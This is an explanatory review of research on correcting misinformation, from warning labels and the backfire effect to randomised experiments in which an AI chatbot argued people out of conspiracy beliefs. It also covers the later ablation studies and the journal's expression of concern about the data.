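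Who applies a warning label makes some difference. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) calls the evidence mixed, but describes a 2020 study in which labels from fact-checkers discouraged sharing more than labels from news media, the public or AI. Giving reasons also helps. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants' average trust, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 for a bare flag from experts, 0.57 for a bare flag from other users, and 0.63 for a note by users that explained what was misleading. Supporters of Joe Biden trusted the notes more (0.68) than supporters of Donald Trump did (0.58), but both averages were above the midpoint.

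A correction can also be more persuasive when it comes from someone who would be expected to stay silent. Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, studied the rumour that Barack Obama's health care reform would create "death panels" to decide whether sick patients received care. Cooperman, in *How to Handle Rumors*, reports that around 30% of Americans believed it in polls from 2009 and 2010. Berinsky told MIT News that the reform actually had provisions to pay doctors for advising patients about their end-of-life options.

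Berinsky's *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015) concludes that statements from unlikely sources can, "under certain circumstances", make people more willing to reject a rumour whatever their politics. Berinsky's later summary (2017) explains that people across the political spectrum found Republicans credible when they spoke out against the death-panel rumour. This is reasonable, as the last row of the table shows, because a Republican senator has little to gain by contradicting a rumour that hurts a Democratic president, and would be very unlikely to do so if the rumour were true.

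This advantage may not extend to every kind of claim. In the second experiment of *Processing political misinformation* (Swire, Berinsky and colleagues, 2017), 960 Americans read false and true statements that Trump had made, then read explanations of whether each was right. The researchers attributed the explanations at random to Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan fact-checking website. Corrections attributed to Republicans reduced belief in the false statements slightly more, but the difference came mainly from Republicans who did not support Trump, and the researchers advise caution about it. They suggest that the false statements may not have been close enough to core Republican positions for a Republican's denial to be surprising.

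### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

If distrust can weaken a correction, strong enough distrust or party loyalty might make it backfire, leaving people more convinced of the false claim. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010) made this backfire effect famous. In a 2005 experiment, conservatives who read a correction of the claim that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq believed the claim more. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in 2006, the correction made conservatives believe it less. They argued that the war had become less important to conservatives in the meantime, so backfire might require an issue closely tied to a person's political identity at that moment.

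Nyhan and Reifler later reported a similar backfire effect for vaccine safety, and other researchers reported one for climate change. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, then tested corrections on 52 polarising issues with more than 10,000 participants. They chose issues where backfire seemed likely, but found it on none of them. Swire and colleagues found no backfire when they corrected Trump's false statements. MIT Sloan quotes Rand as saying that he and Martel saw no evidence of it even among the participants who were furthest to the right and least trusting of fact-checkers. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) summarises the research as showing that backfire is uncommon and that people of all parties generally move towards the truth. It also cites evidence that party sometimes matters, including that Facebook's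 and Twitter's own labels worked less well on Republicans.

Corrections might still backfire in special cases. In Ecker and Antonio's second experiment, reliance on the false claim averaged 5.88 after a correction from an untrustworthy source and 4.93 after no correction. This matches the prediction in the table for a source who seems to be hiding something. But the difference only just reached statistical significance, and the experiment was small and not designed to test for backfire, so the result could easily be chance.

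Nyhan himself later argued, in *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), that other researchers and the media had exaggerated how general his finding was. He wrote that corrections usually make beliefs more accurate, but that the improvement often fades, or politicians and media outlets undo it by repeating a falsehood that people would rather believe. A false belief can therefore last for years even if every correction works at first.

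Nyhan's account seems more plausible than widespread backfire because it requires only that the effects of corrections fade, as many experiments have found, and that politicians repeat their claims. It also makes survey experiments on party loyalty harder to interpret, because a loyal Republican who accepts a correction during a ten-minute survey may hear the claim again that evening from someone they trust far more than a researcher.

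### Accepting the fact and keeping the vote

Party loyalty may affect what people do with a fact more than whether they accept it. Swire and colleagues ran their first experiment in November 2015, when Trump was one of 14 candidates for the Republican nomination. The 1,776 Americans in the final sample rated four true and four false statements from his campaign, including the false claim that vaccines cause autism. The statements were attributed to Trump in half of the conditions and had no source in the other half. Participants then read a short explanation of why each statement was true or false, which cited a non-partisan body such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They rated the statements again either immediately or after a week.

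Before the explanations, Republicans who supported Trump believed a statement more if they knew it was his, and Democrats believed it less, whether it was true or false. The explanations then changed beliefs substantially in every group. Trump's supporters still believed the false statements more than others did, but they had also believed them more at the start.

Swire and colleagues considered whether supporters might show "motivated forgetting", accepting a correction but then forgetting it faster than other people. Belief in the false statements partly returned over the week, but the researchers did not detect a difference in speed between supporters and opponents. They concluded that partisan effects seemed to matter less than the general tendency to return to old assumptions.

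The corrections made Trump's supporters only slightly less likely to say they would vote for him, and this did not depend on whether the statements carried his name. In the second experiment, in July 2016, their stated likelihood of voting for him fell by 0.21 on a 10-point scale. Republicans who changed their beliefs about his false statements the most were no more likely than other Republicans to change their voting intentions.

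One reason may be that voters expect politicians to say false things and choose them for other reasons, in which case they can accept a correction and stay loyal without contradiction. The design may also have hidden an effect, because participants learned that Trump had been right as often as he had been wrong, and the true statements could have offset the false ones. The researchers raise this possibility and suggest varying the proportion of false statements. The result also agrees with Coppock and co-authors' experiments, in which fact-checks affected factual beliefs much more than feelings about politicians.

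### Republicans and the belief in election fraud

Correcting the belief that fraud decided the 2020 election is a harder test than correcting scattered campaign statements, because for many voters rejecting the result has become part of being a Republican. Earlier attempts to change this belief had mostly failed. Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022) found that fact-checks of Trump's claims about the election did not raise Republicans' confidence in elections. Carey and colleagues (2025) successfully debunked specific false claims about Arizona's 2022 election for governor but did not change people's broader beliefs about fraud. Biggers and colleagues (2023) mailed Californian voters information about ballot security and found no increase in turnout.

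Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, wondered whether these corrections had been too short. In the four days before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 871 conservative Republicans to one of two online courses. The treated group worked through about 24 modules on elections, including ballot chain of custody and voting by non-citizens. The modules debunked false claims by both parties, such as the Democratic claim that Trump's campaign had worked with Russian officials to alter vote counts in 2016. The control group took a similar course on the three branches of government.

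Both courses included quizzes, infographics, space for notes and an AI assistant that could explain the material. Participants had to answer a module's questions correctly before they could leave it. They received bonuses for correct answers, and the researchers told them that their opinions about elections would not affect their pay. Participants earned $8.85 on average.

The main outcomes were two sets of questions, one on American elections in general and one on the 2020 election, each scored from 0 (no confidence) to 100. The course raised confidence in elections by 9.6 points more than the control course (d = 0.64) and confidence in the 2020 result by 10.9 points more (d = 0.71). Among people who started below the midpoint, the gains were 14.7 and 15.2 points. Expectations about the coming 2024 election also improved by 8.5 points, although the course never discussed it directly.

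Party identity did not seem to protect the belief as motivated reasoning might predict. In this experiment, Republicans who knew more about politics changed their views more, whereas one view of partisan bias is that skill or knowledge makes people better at defending their side's position. Participants who scored higher on the final test of the election material also gained more confidence, while scores on the control course's test made no difference. This suggests that learning the facts changed their minds, although people already open to the message may have studied harder.

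Participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Stagnaro and colleagues argue that any such pressure would have affected both groups equally, because the two courses had the same format and incentives. This is only partly convincing, since two dozen modules debunking fraud make the desired answer much more obvious than a course on the branches of government does. The difference that remained two weeks later is reassuring, because the pressure should have been weaker by then.

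At the follow-up, after Trump had won, the treated group was still more confident than the control group, by 3.6 points for elections in general (38% of the immediate effect) and 3.4 points for the 2020 election (32%). The word "durably" in the title therefore somewhat overstates the result. These figures may be too low, because the researchers assumed that everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their original views, and the control group had become slightly more confident in the meantime, perhaps partly due to its candidate's win.

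The earlier studies used much weaker treatments, and the voter mailing measured turnout rather than belief, so their findings about brief corrections could all be correct. The new experiment contradicts one explanation for why those corrections failed, that Republicans' beliefs about election fraud are too tied to their identity for evidence to change. Stagnaro and colleagues think many of these voters had been giving more weight to sources they trusted, such as Fox News or Trump, which is not necessarily irrational.

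The participants were not typical Republicans, however. Before random assignment, the researchers excluded 263 of the 1,134 people they had recruited, some because they did not want to take part in a long study. Stagnaro and colleagues acknowledge that those who stayed may have been unusually open to new information. The course also differed from a single fact-check in its length, quizzes, payments and attention to both parties' false claims, and the experiment did not test these features separately.

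## What did the first large experiment with a debunking chatbot find?

The course that raised Republicans' confidence in elections gave everyone the same two dozen modules, but a standard course may not address why a particular person believes a conspiracy theory. Two people who think the moon landings were fake may rely on different evidence, and committed believers often know more about their theory than the sceptics who argue with them. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier debunking had failed for these reasons. They thought an LLM might do better because it has information on almost any theory and can respond to the specific evidence a person gives.

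The researchers tested this in early 2024 and published the results in *Science* that September. In June 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the data, and the researchers have since revised their sample sizes. The effect sizes in the 2024 article come from the uncorrected analysis, but the researchers report that the corrected results are similar.

### From a typed belief to a second rating

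The first experiment ran from 19 to 22 January 2024 with Americans from a paid online panel, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants first rated 15 popular conspiracy theories and did an unrelated task. They then described the theory they would discuss, which did not have to be one of the 15. They also explained how they reconciled their evidence with the accepted explanation.

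Of the 1,055 people who got as far as rating the AI's one-sentence summary, 72.2% believed a conspiracy theory. Another 20.6% said they believed none, or described something the AI did not classify as a conspiracy theory. The rest rated their own theory below 50 or said the AI had summarised it wrongly.

Before the conversation, the researchers gave the AI the participant's theory, rating and written reasons, entering the reasons as the participant's opening message. They instructed it to use simple language and "very effectively persuade" the person to give up the belief. The AI's first message therefore responded to the participant's own reasons. The participant then typed an answer, and the exchange went on for three rounds. The AI's messages often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists. It could not search the internet, so it relied on its training.

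The researchers told participants that they were talking to an AI. They expected this, if anything, to weaken the effect, because earlier studies had typically found people less receptive to corrections and advice labelled as coming from AI.

The control group's chats had the same structure but were about medical care, firefighters or pets. Results did not differ between the three topics, so the researchers combined them. Everyone then rated the summary a second time.

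In a second experiment, in February and March 2024, the researchers dropped the list of 15 theories, since reading it might have suggested ideas to participants. They defined conspiracy theories for participants instead of asking directly which ones they believed, and disabled pasting so that participants could not paste in answers written by a chatbot. This time 64.6% described a theory they believed.

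### How far belief fell

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Believers in the 2024 analysis | 774 | 1,553 |
| Believers after the corrected screening | 748 | 1,346 |
| Fall in the treated group | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall in the control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Effect net of the control group, in points | 16.8 (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7) | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |
| Effect size (d) | 1.15 | 0.79 |

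The widely reported figure of "about 20%" describes only the treated group. When the control group's change is subtracted and the two experiments are weighted by their corrected sample sizes, the average effect is about 14 points on the 100-point scale.

In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treated group ended below 50, the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. MIT Sloan's press release *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) described this as about one in four participants having "disavowed" their theory. That is too strong, because 50 means "uncertain" and someone who ended at 45 was only slightly below that.

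Participants rated a sentence the AI had written to summarize their theory, so their ratings could have fallen because they rejected a detail in that sentence while still believing the theory. Costello and colleagues checked this for 303 people whose theory closely resembled one of the 15 on the list. These people's ratings of the list's own wording fell by 12.0 points more than the control group's (d = 0.70), so the result does not depend on the AI's summaries.

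### Ten days and two months later

The researchers invited the first experiment's participants back after ten days, when 631 responded, and after two months, when 529 did. Average belief in the focal theory had hardly changed since the end of the conversation, with an estimated change of 0.63 points after ten days and 0.03 points after two months. The 95% interval for the two-month change runs from about −2.2 to 2.3 points, so belief might have rebounded by up to a seventh of the original effect.

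Such durability is very unusual, since ordinary political fact-checks lose about half their effect in a week. Costello and colleagues take it as a sign that participants had thought the arguments through, because persuasion that relies on emotion or superficial cues tends to fade sooner. That is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, since detailed refutations of myths also wear off in experiments where people read them carefully. Many of the theories also concern old events, such as the assassination of John F. Kennedy, so participants may have heard little in the following weeks that would revive their belief.

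Drop-out is a more serious concern for the follow-ups than for the first session, when only 1.8% of participants dropped out after random assignment. By the two-month survey, about 32% of the treated group and 31% of the control group had dropped out. These rates are almost equal, and the treated participants who returned had started with about the same beliefs as those who did not. But those who returned may still have changed their minds by a different amount than those who dropped out.

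When the researchers assumed that everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original rating, they still found an effect of 12.7 points. They assumed that 14% of people were missing, which is close to the drop-out at ten days but less than half the 32% at two months. Multiplying the immediate effect of 16.8 points by the 68% who returned at two months gives a rough estimate of 11.4 points. Even on this harsh assumption, about two thirds of the effect would have lasted two months, far more than most fact-checks achieve. However, only the first experiment had follow-ups, and the effects of AI dialogues on other subjects have not always lasted as well.

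### People who were sure, and theories that mattered to them

The researchers sorted the participants' theories into 12 types. The conversations significantly reduced belief in all but one type, and the effect did not differ significantly between types overall. Belief that fraud decided the 2020 election fell by 10.6 points more than in the control group, and belief in theories about the COVID-19 pandemic fell by 11.8 points more. The election figure is close to that of the long online course, though the two studies measured different things in different people.

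Participants in the second experiment also rated how important the theory was to their understanding of the world, from 0 to 8. The conversation reduced belief less among people who considered the theory more important. Among those who gave the highest rating, the reduction was 5.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 11.4. The article's abstract correctly states that the effect occurred "even among participants with deeply entrenched beliefs", but it might have been very small in the most committed group.

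Other evidence on firm believers is more encouraging. People in the top tenth for general conspiracy belief, who endorsed virtually all of the 15 theories on the list, still moved by 9.1 points. The researchers used a causal forest, a machine-learning method for finding groups that respond differently to a treatment, and found no group that was unaffected by the conversations. The estimated effects ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the dialogue with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and found an effect of 9.8 points among people who called their theory very or extremely important, compared with 14.7 points among everyone else. The difference could be due to chance.

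These participants were not necessarily firm believers in the everyday sense, since someone can rate a theory 100 in an online survey without organising any part of their life around it. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know whether the AI would persuade people who take part in conspiracy groups or events.

### Other theories and intended behaviour

In the first experiment, participants rated the list of 15 theories again after the conversation. The researchers excluded any theory that matched a participant's own, so that the remaining ratings could show only spillover to beliefs the AI had not discussed. The treated group's average rating fell by 3.1 points and the control group's rose by 1.6 (d = 0.21). After two months, the treated group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level.

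These averages include many theories that participants had never believed, whose ratings had little room to fall. Among theories that a participant had rated above 50, ratings dropped by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 points in the control group (d = 0.53). The control group's drop looks like regression to the mean. The gap between the groups was about 6.1 points at first and 5.3 points two months later.

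Participants who argued with the AI about one conspiracy theory also became slightly more sceptical of others, and remained so. This change was much smaller than the change in their belief in the theory they had discussed. The experiment does not show whether they had learned something general about how conspiracy theories go wrong or had only become more cautious about giving high ratings.

In the second experiment, treated participants were more willing than the control group to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Both differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. Their intention to join a protest supporting the theory fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and few had wanted to protest before the treatment.

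Costello and colleagues also tried to measure something closer to real behaviour by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asking the participant to sign it. The petitions were unusable because many did not clearly oppose the theory. For a participant who believed the government was concealing aliens, the AI wrote a petition calling for more transparency about aliens, which a believer would gladly sign. The researchers later asked other people to judge the petitions. Of the 404 that at least two people judged, only 199 opposed the theory in the view of most of their judges. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about what participants did after the survey.

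### Were the AI's arguments true?

An AI could also persuade people with invented evidence, so the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 claims from example conversations covering 11 major groups of theories. The fact-checker rated 127 of the claims (99.2%) true, one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative bias.

The figure is reassuring, but it comes from one person's judgement of a small sample of conversations. In later experiments, Costello and colleagues had an AI extract the factual claims from conversations with a GPT-4 model and counted about 26 per conversation. If one claim in 128 is misleading and such claims occur independently, nearly one conversation in five would contain at least one misleading claim. True claims can also give a wrong impression by leaving things out, which checking them one at a time would not catch.

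About 1.2% of participants named a theory that the researchers considered unambiguously true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The AI was also instructed to argue against these theories, but participants' belief in them did not fall. If anything, it rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, although the 95% interval runs from −39 to 52 because there were only about 30 such people. The effect differed significantly from the effect on the other theories, which suggests that the conversations did not simply reduce belief in whatever theory people named. GPT-4 Turbo may have been unwilling to deny well-documented facts, or participants may have recognised weak arguments.

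### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In February 2026 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, gave the article its Newcomb Cleveland Prize. Four months later the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while editors look into it. According to Phelan's summary for the association, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had learned of inconsistencies that made some of the article's exact numbers hard to reproduce from the public data. They investigated and found that the article and the published analysis code had applied the screening criteria differently, and that an error in merging code had added "spliced" rows to the public dataset that did not belong there.

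Some of the inconsistencies appear in the accepted manuscript. Its abstract gives 2,190 participants, but the two samples of 774 and 1,553 add up to 2,327. The second sample's gender figures cover only 1,407 people, or 90.6% of the sample. The same percentage of participants agreed that the AI had summarised their belief correctly. According to the manuscript, the researchers excluded everyone else, so the sample of 1,553 probably included people who should have been excluded.

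On 29 September 2026, the researchers deposited corrected data in a new version of the study's public archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The correct screening leaves 748 people in the first experiment, 3% fewer than before, and 1,346 in the second, 13% fewer. Of these 2,094 people, the main analyses include the 2,044 who gave a rating both before and after the conversation. A separate table in the archive lists the people who entered more than once and the attempts that the researchers kept. The researchers also chose the standard errors that their original code had calculated, although the manuscript describes a different kind. That choice changes the margins of error but not the estimates.

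According to the corrected archive, the reduction in belief was still about 20% and remained after two months. Phelan reports that the researchers say the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the conclusions would change, but declined to give details while *Science* was reviewing the new analysis (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The journal does not appear to have published a final correction by early December 2026.

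The problems seem unlikely to overturn the main result. Wrongly including 13% of a sample could not easily create a 12-point effect, especially if those people were randomly assigned like everyone else. If their beliefs had shifted twice as much as everyone else's, removing them would lower the estimate from 12.3 points to about 10.9. Smaller effects have less room for error, such as the one among people who rated their theory as extremely important, where the interval almost touched zero. So far, only the researchers themselves have said that nothing important changed.

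### Paid volunteers and polite answers

All the participants were Americans who take surveys for money. They may be more patient and more open to argument than most people, and the researchers screened out anyone whose writing was incoherent or careless. Costello and colleagues found that their later samples, from the same panel company, had more graduates than the American population (56%, against 36% of adults aged 25 and over) and fewer Christians (45% against 62%).

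The researchers reply that participants signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, and that few left when they found out. They have not found that the effect reliably depends on age, education, religion or party. In 2024 they also ran a smaller experiment through Lucid, a supplier whose respondents are less attentive and mostly answer commercial surveys, and found an effect of 11.0 points (d = 0.53). This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to diligent survey-takers, but we can infer little from it about people who would never agree to take a survey or talk to a debunking chatbot.

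Participants might also have lowered their ratings to please the researchers, since the AI had just told the treated group, but not the control group, that their theory was false. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues argue that politeness would not last two months. This is only partly convincing, since the follow-ups asked the same question in the same kind of survey, and some people may have remembered what the study was for. A newer experiment by Costello's team gives a better reply. When the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary dialogue. Participants in both groups could guess equally well what the researchers wanted, so a wish to please cannot explain most of the difference.

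### Evidence from outside the original experiments

Anyone can try the chatbot at debunkbot.com, which the researchers set up before the article came out. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined data from the site's visitors. More than 30,000 had arrived by January 2025, but the vast majority left without finishing a conversation. He calls his analysis a replication, but it does not re-examine the original experiments, and the visitors chose to come and were not assigned to a control group.

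Among the visitors whose data Dollman could use, 61% were less certain of their theory after the conversation, 23% had not changed and 17% were more certain. Without a control group, it is unclear whether the chatbot caused any of these changes. Dollman also suspects that many visitors were joking or trying to beat the bot, since the site invites them to "Test your beliefs against an AI".

The visitors were also far from representative of Americans. Of them, 68% leaned Democratic and 11.5% leaned Republican, and more had a doctorate than had stopped at high school. About a third refused to share their data, and Dollman points out that people suspicious enough to refuse are the ones researchers would most like to study. His figures are at least consistent with the experiments, and they come from unpaid participants.

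Later experiments with control groups are stronger evidence. When Costello and colleagues repeated the study with 903 believers and GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue and by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat (d = 0.88). Of the treated participants who started above the midpoint, 23.1% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Treated participants were more likely to drop out (5.1% against 2.4%), but counting everyone who left as unchanged still gave an effect of 12.5 points. The new experiment did not use the faulty dataset, so it is good evidence that the immediate effect is real, though the same three researchers ran it with nearly the same procedure.

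The best-known independent confirmation comes from Brendan Nyhan, whose early work made the backfire effect famous and who has spent years documenting how corrections fail. He told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College. But Retraction Watch did not report the sample sizes, the effect sizes, or whether the experiments followed participants for weeks afterwards. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that a conversation with an AI lowers belief immediately than that the reduction lasts for two months.

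## Is it the evidence, the conversation or the machine that changes minds?

An AI dialogue differs from an ordinary fact-check in several ways. The chatbot answers a believer's own reasons with relevant facts, stays patient through several rounds of argument, and may seem more neutral than a human opponent. Any of these could explain why the dialogues in Costello and colleagues' 2024 study reduced conspiracy beliefs more than most earlier debunking had. The explanation matters because a doctor or a worried relative could try the same arguments, but could not copy an effect that came from deference to a machine. That effect might also weaken as people grew more suspicious of AI.

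### Four explanations and what they predict

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues consider four explanations, which could all be partly true.

The simplest explanation is that the content of the arguments changes minds. Many believers may never have heard a detailed answer to the evidence that convinced them, and may revise their belief once they do. If so, an AI that cannot use evidence or reasoning should have little effect on belief, and changing its tone, label or format should not matter much.

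Another possibility is that people defer to the AI. Psychologists use the term "machine heuristic" for the assumption that machines are more objective and accurate than people. The instructions in these experiments encourage that assumption by describing the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental". If people are deferring, the effect should shrink when they learn that the AI is meant to persuade them, think they are talking to a human, or already distrust AI.

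The conversational format might also persuade people. A chatbot doesn't get annoyed, admitting a mistake to it may be less embarrassing than admitting one to a person, and its repeated replies could wear down objections. Deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold long, respectful conversations with voters, has produced unusually durable changes in attitudes. If the format explains the effect, a single message should do much worse than a dialogue, and a friendly conversation should still work without evidence.

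The fall in belief might also be partly an artefact of how the researchers measured it. Participants wrote out their evidence just before they first rated their belief, which may have affected that rating. The sentence they rated often included some of this evidence, so, as in 2024, a lower rating might mean only that they had rejected one of its details. If these problems inflated the effect, it should be smaller when researchers ask for the first rating earlier or leave the evidence out of the sentence.

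### Removing one feature at a time

Costello and colleagues tested these explanations in two experiments with a total of 2,193 American believers. In the first, 1,290 people talked to GPT-4 for three rounds. The researchers randomly assigned 333 of them to the standard dialogue and the rest to one of seven versions, each with one feature changed.

In two versions, the researchers changed the AI's instructions but still let it use evidence. They told it either to give accurate information about the theory without trying to persuade, or to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. The short replies averaged 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and contained about a third fewer factual claims. In two more versions, the researchers kept the AI's instructions the same but told participants either that it would try to change their minds or that they would be debating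 it.

Two other versions changed how the study measured belief. In one, the summary that participants rated left out their specific evidence. In the other, participants rated their belief before explaining their evidence. In the last version, the researchers told the AI to persuade people without "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" or other appeals to reason, though it still had to clearly call the theory false.

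| Version of the dialogue | People | Fall in belief, in points | Difference from the standard dialogue (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 333 | 10.9 | |
| AI informs, does not try to persuade | 127 | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Short replies | 137 | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Participants know the AI wants to persuade them | 132 | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
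| Rated sentence leaves out the evidence | 164 | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Belief rated before explaining the evidence | 137 | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

The differences in the last column adjust for participants' starting ratings, so they do not exactly match the gaps between the falls.

Only banning the AI from using evidence and reasoning made a detectable difference. Of the participants who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it after this version, compared with 16.5% after the standard dialogue. Belief fell by 3.8 points under the ban, but the AI's effect may be smaller than that because this experiment had no untreated control group. Subtracting the 1.4-point fall in the second experiment's control group leaves about 2.4 points without evidence and 9.5 with it, so the effect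 under the ban was roughly a quarter of the standard one.

The other six results are less conclusive than they look. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect, so the experiment would probably have missed a change that removed a third of the effect. For the version that told participants the AI's aim, the interval includes a loss of slightly more than half. However, the researchers estimated a 97% probability that this version kept at least half of the effect, and higher probabilities for the other five.

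Pooling the six versions gives a more precise estimate. On average they reduced belief by 0.6 points more than the standard dialogue (95% interval −2.1 to 3.3), so these features probably do not matter much as a group. But the researchers changed only one feature at a time. If two features can substitute for each other, removing just one would show no effect. For example, either a neutral image or a friendly tone might be enough to make people listen.

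The idea that the effect is a measurement artifact has the least support. Neither change to the questions reduced the effect, and people who rated their belief before explaining it gave about the same starting rating as everyone else (82.5 versus 80.5).

### What the AI did without evidence

Costello and colleagues published excerpts from conversations in which the AI gave no evidence. One participant believed that the Rothschilds and Rockefellers control the world. The AI spoke of an "intricate tapestry of humanity", and the participant's belief rating went from 100 to 99. Another believed that the Illuminati run society. The AI compared this idea to organising a potluck dinner for thousands of guests, and the rating fell from 85 to 65. A third believed in a cover-up of UFO sightings, and their rating fell from 85 to 10 after a conversation that began with childhood stories of hidden treasure.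 A few people changed their minds a great deal without evidence, although any single rating could have changed for other reasons.

These conversations contained an average of 0.7 specific empirical claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The AI used analogies and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of its first messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11.

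The ban stopped the AI from reasoning and from using facts, sources or alternative explanations. The conversations may also have been worse. About 24% of participants in this group complained that the AI was off topic or superficial, compared with 4% in the other groups. An experienced human storyteller might persuade more people without facts than an AI whose instructions forbid it to reason. The experiment shows that evidence and reasoning together account for most of this AI's effect, but it does not show which of these elements is essential. It also does not show that the facts have to be true, because the researchers did not tell the AI to use false ones.

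There is better evidence that rapport alone is not enough. Another AI model rated the opening messages for rapport. Messages without evidence scored about the same as the standard ones but persuaded far less. Messages that only informed scored much lower, by 1.42 standard deviations, but were not detectably less persuasive.

Across four of the versions, belief also fell further when the AI's first message relied more on evidence and rebuttal (4.9 points per standard deviation) or on sources and expert opinion (3.2 points). Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear relationship with belief change. These correlations could partly reflect differences between participants, since someone who gives specific, checkable reasons invites a specific rebuttal and may also be easier to persuade.

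Participants' explanations are consistent with this. Those whose ratings had fallen mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. Among those whose ratings had not changed, some complained that the AI gave no sources or was biased towards an official story, and one wrote, "I have zero trust in AI". People do not always know why they changed their minds, so the randomised comparisons deserve more weight.

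If the AI works by supplying facts people have not heard, those who have already heard many counterarguments should change their beliefs less. Costello and colleagues found no sign of this in their second experiment. However, participants who said the counterarguments they had heard were weak did change their beliefs less. This may mean quality matters more than novelty, though a person who thinks every counterargument is weak may just be harder to persuade.

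Evidence also seems to matter in political persuasion. Costello and colleagues cite experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots discussing the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections were much less persuasive when they could not use factual claims. They also cite Hackenburg and co-authors (2025), who found that telling an AI to use many facts was the most effective strategy on British political issues.

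### One message instead of a conversation

Costello and colleagues' second experiment, which repeated the 2024 study with GPT-5.2, directly tested the effect of the conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 364 of the 903 believers to read a single AI message based on the reasons they had written down. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message and by 14.6 after the full dialogue.

Relative to the control group, the single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a 95% interval from 58% to 101%. The researchers put the probability that the dialogue was more effective at 97%, but its advantage was probably under 5 points. More people also dropped out of the dialogue (5.1%) than out of the single-message group (0.8%). If everyone who dropped out is counted as unmoved, the message had 82% of the dialogue's effect.

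So the back-and-forth helps a little at most. This agrees with a 2022 experiment, cited by Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, in which a chatbot that argued for the safety of genetically modified food did no better than a list of the same arguments.

The single message was still the AI's personal reply to each participant's explanation of what they believed and why. The experiment does not show how well a leaflet or general article about the same theory would have worked, so tailoring could account for much of the advantage over ordinary fact-checks.

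### A chatbot that only asks questions

Meyer and colleagues tested almost the opposite kind of chatbot in April 2024. It used street epistemology, a way of talking to people about how they came to believe something and how reliable that method is, without arguing for the other side. The chatbot asked participants for their reasons and then for their doubts, and offered no counterevidence.

The participants were American adults, and the survey sample of 2,036 roughly matched the census. They rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10, and for each person the researchers picked a theory the person believed, the one rated closest to 8. Some people then talked to the chatbot. Others wrote either their reasons for the belief or their reservations about it, without any AI. A separate group wrote their reservations about an ordinary food claim, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

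Belief fell significantly in all four groups. The chatbot did no better than the writing tasks. The drop seemed largest among people who wrote about their reservations, but no difference between groups was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that reflection can weaken belief without new facts.

That may be true, but the experiment cannot show it, because every group had a task that might lower belief. The researchers chose people for their high ratings, so regression to the mean would have caused some of the fall anyway. Beliefs about food fell equally, which fits this explanation and also fits the idea that reflection makes people more cautious about any claim, including true ones.

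This also makes it hard to compare the size of the effect with that of the evidence-based dialogues, which lowered belief by 13 points more than an unrelated chat did on a 100-point scale. It is easier to compare which people changed their minds. Meyer and colleagues found no significant change among the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies, but in the 2024 experiments of Costello and colleagues, evidence reduced belief even among the tenth with the strongest general belief in conspiracies. The two teams measured this tendency differently, but the contrast suggests that questions mostly weaken beliefs that people hold lightly, whereas evidence can also persuade more convinced believers.

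### Does it matter that the messenger is an AI?

Participants changed their beliefs almost as much when they knew that the AI wanted to persuade them, which is hard to explain if they were deferring to a machine they saw as neutral. But they still knew it was a machine, so this result doesn't rule out that knowing this influenced them in some other way.

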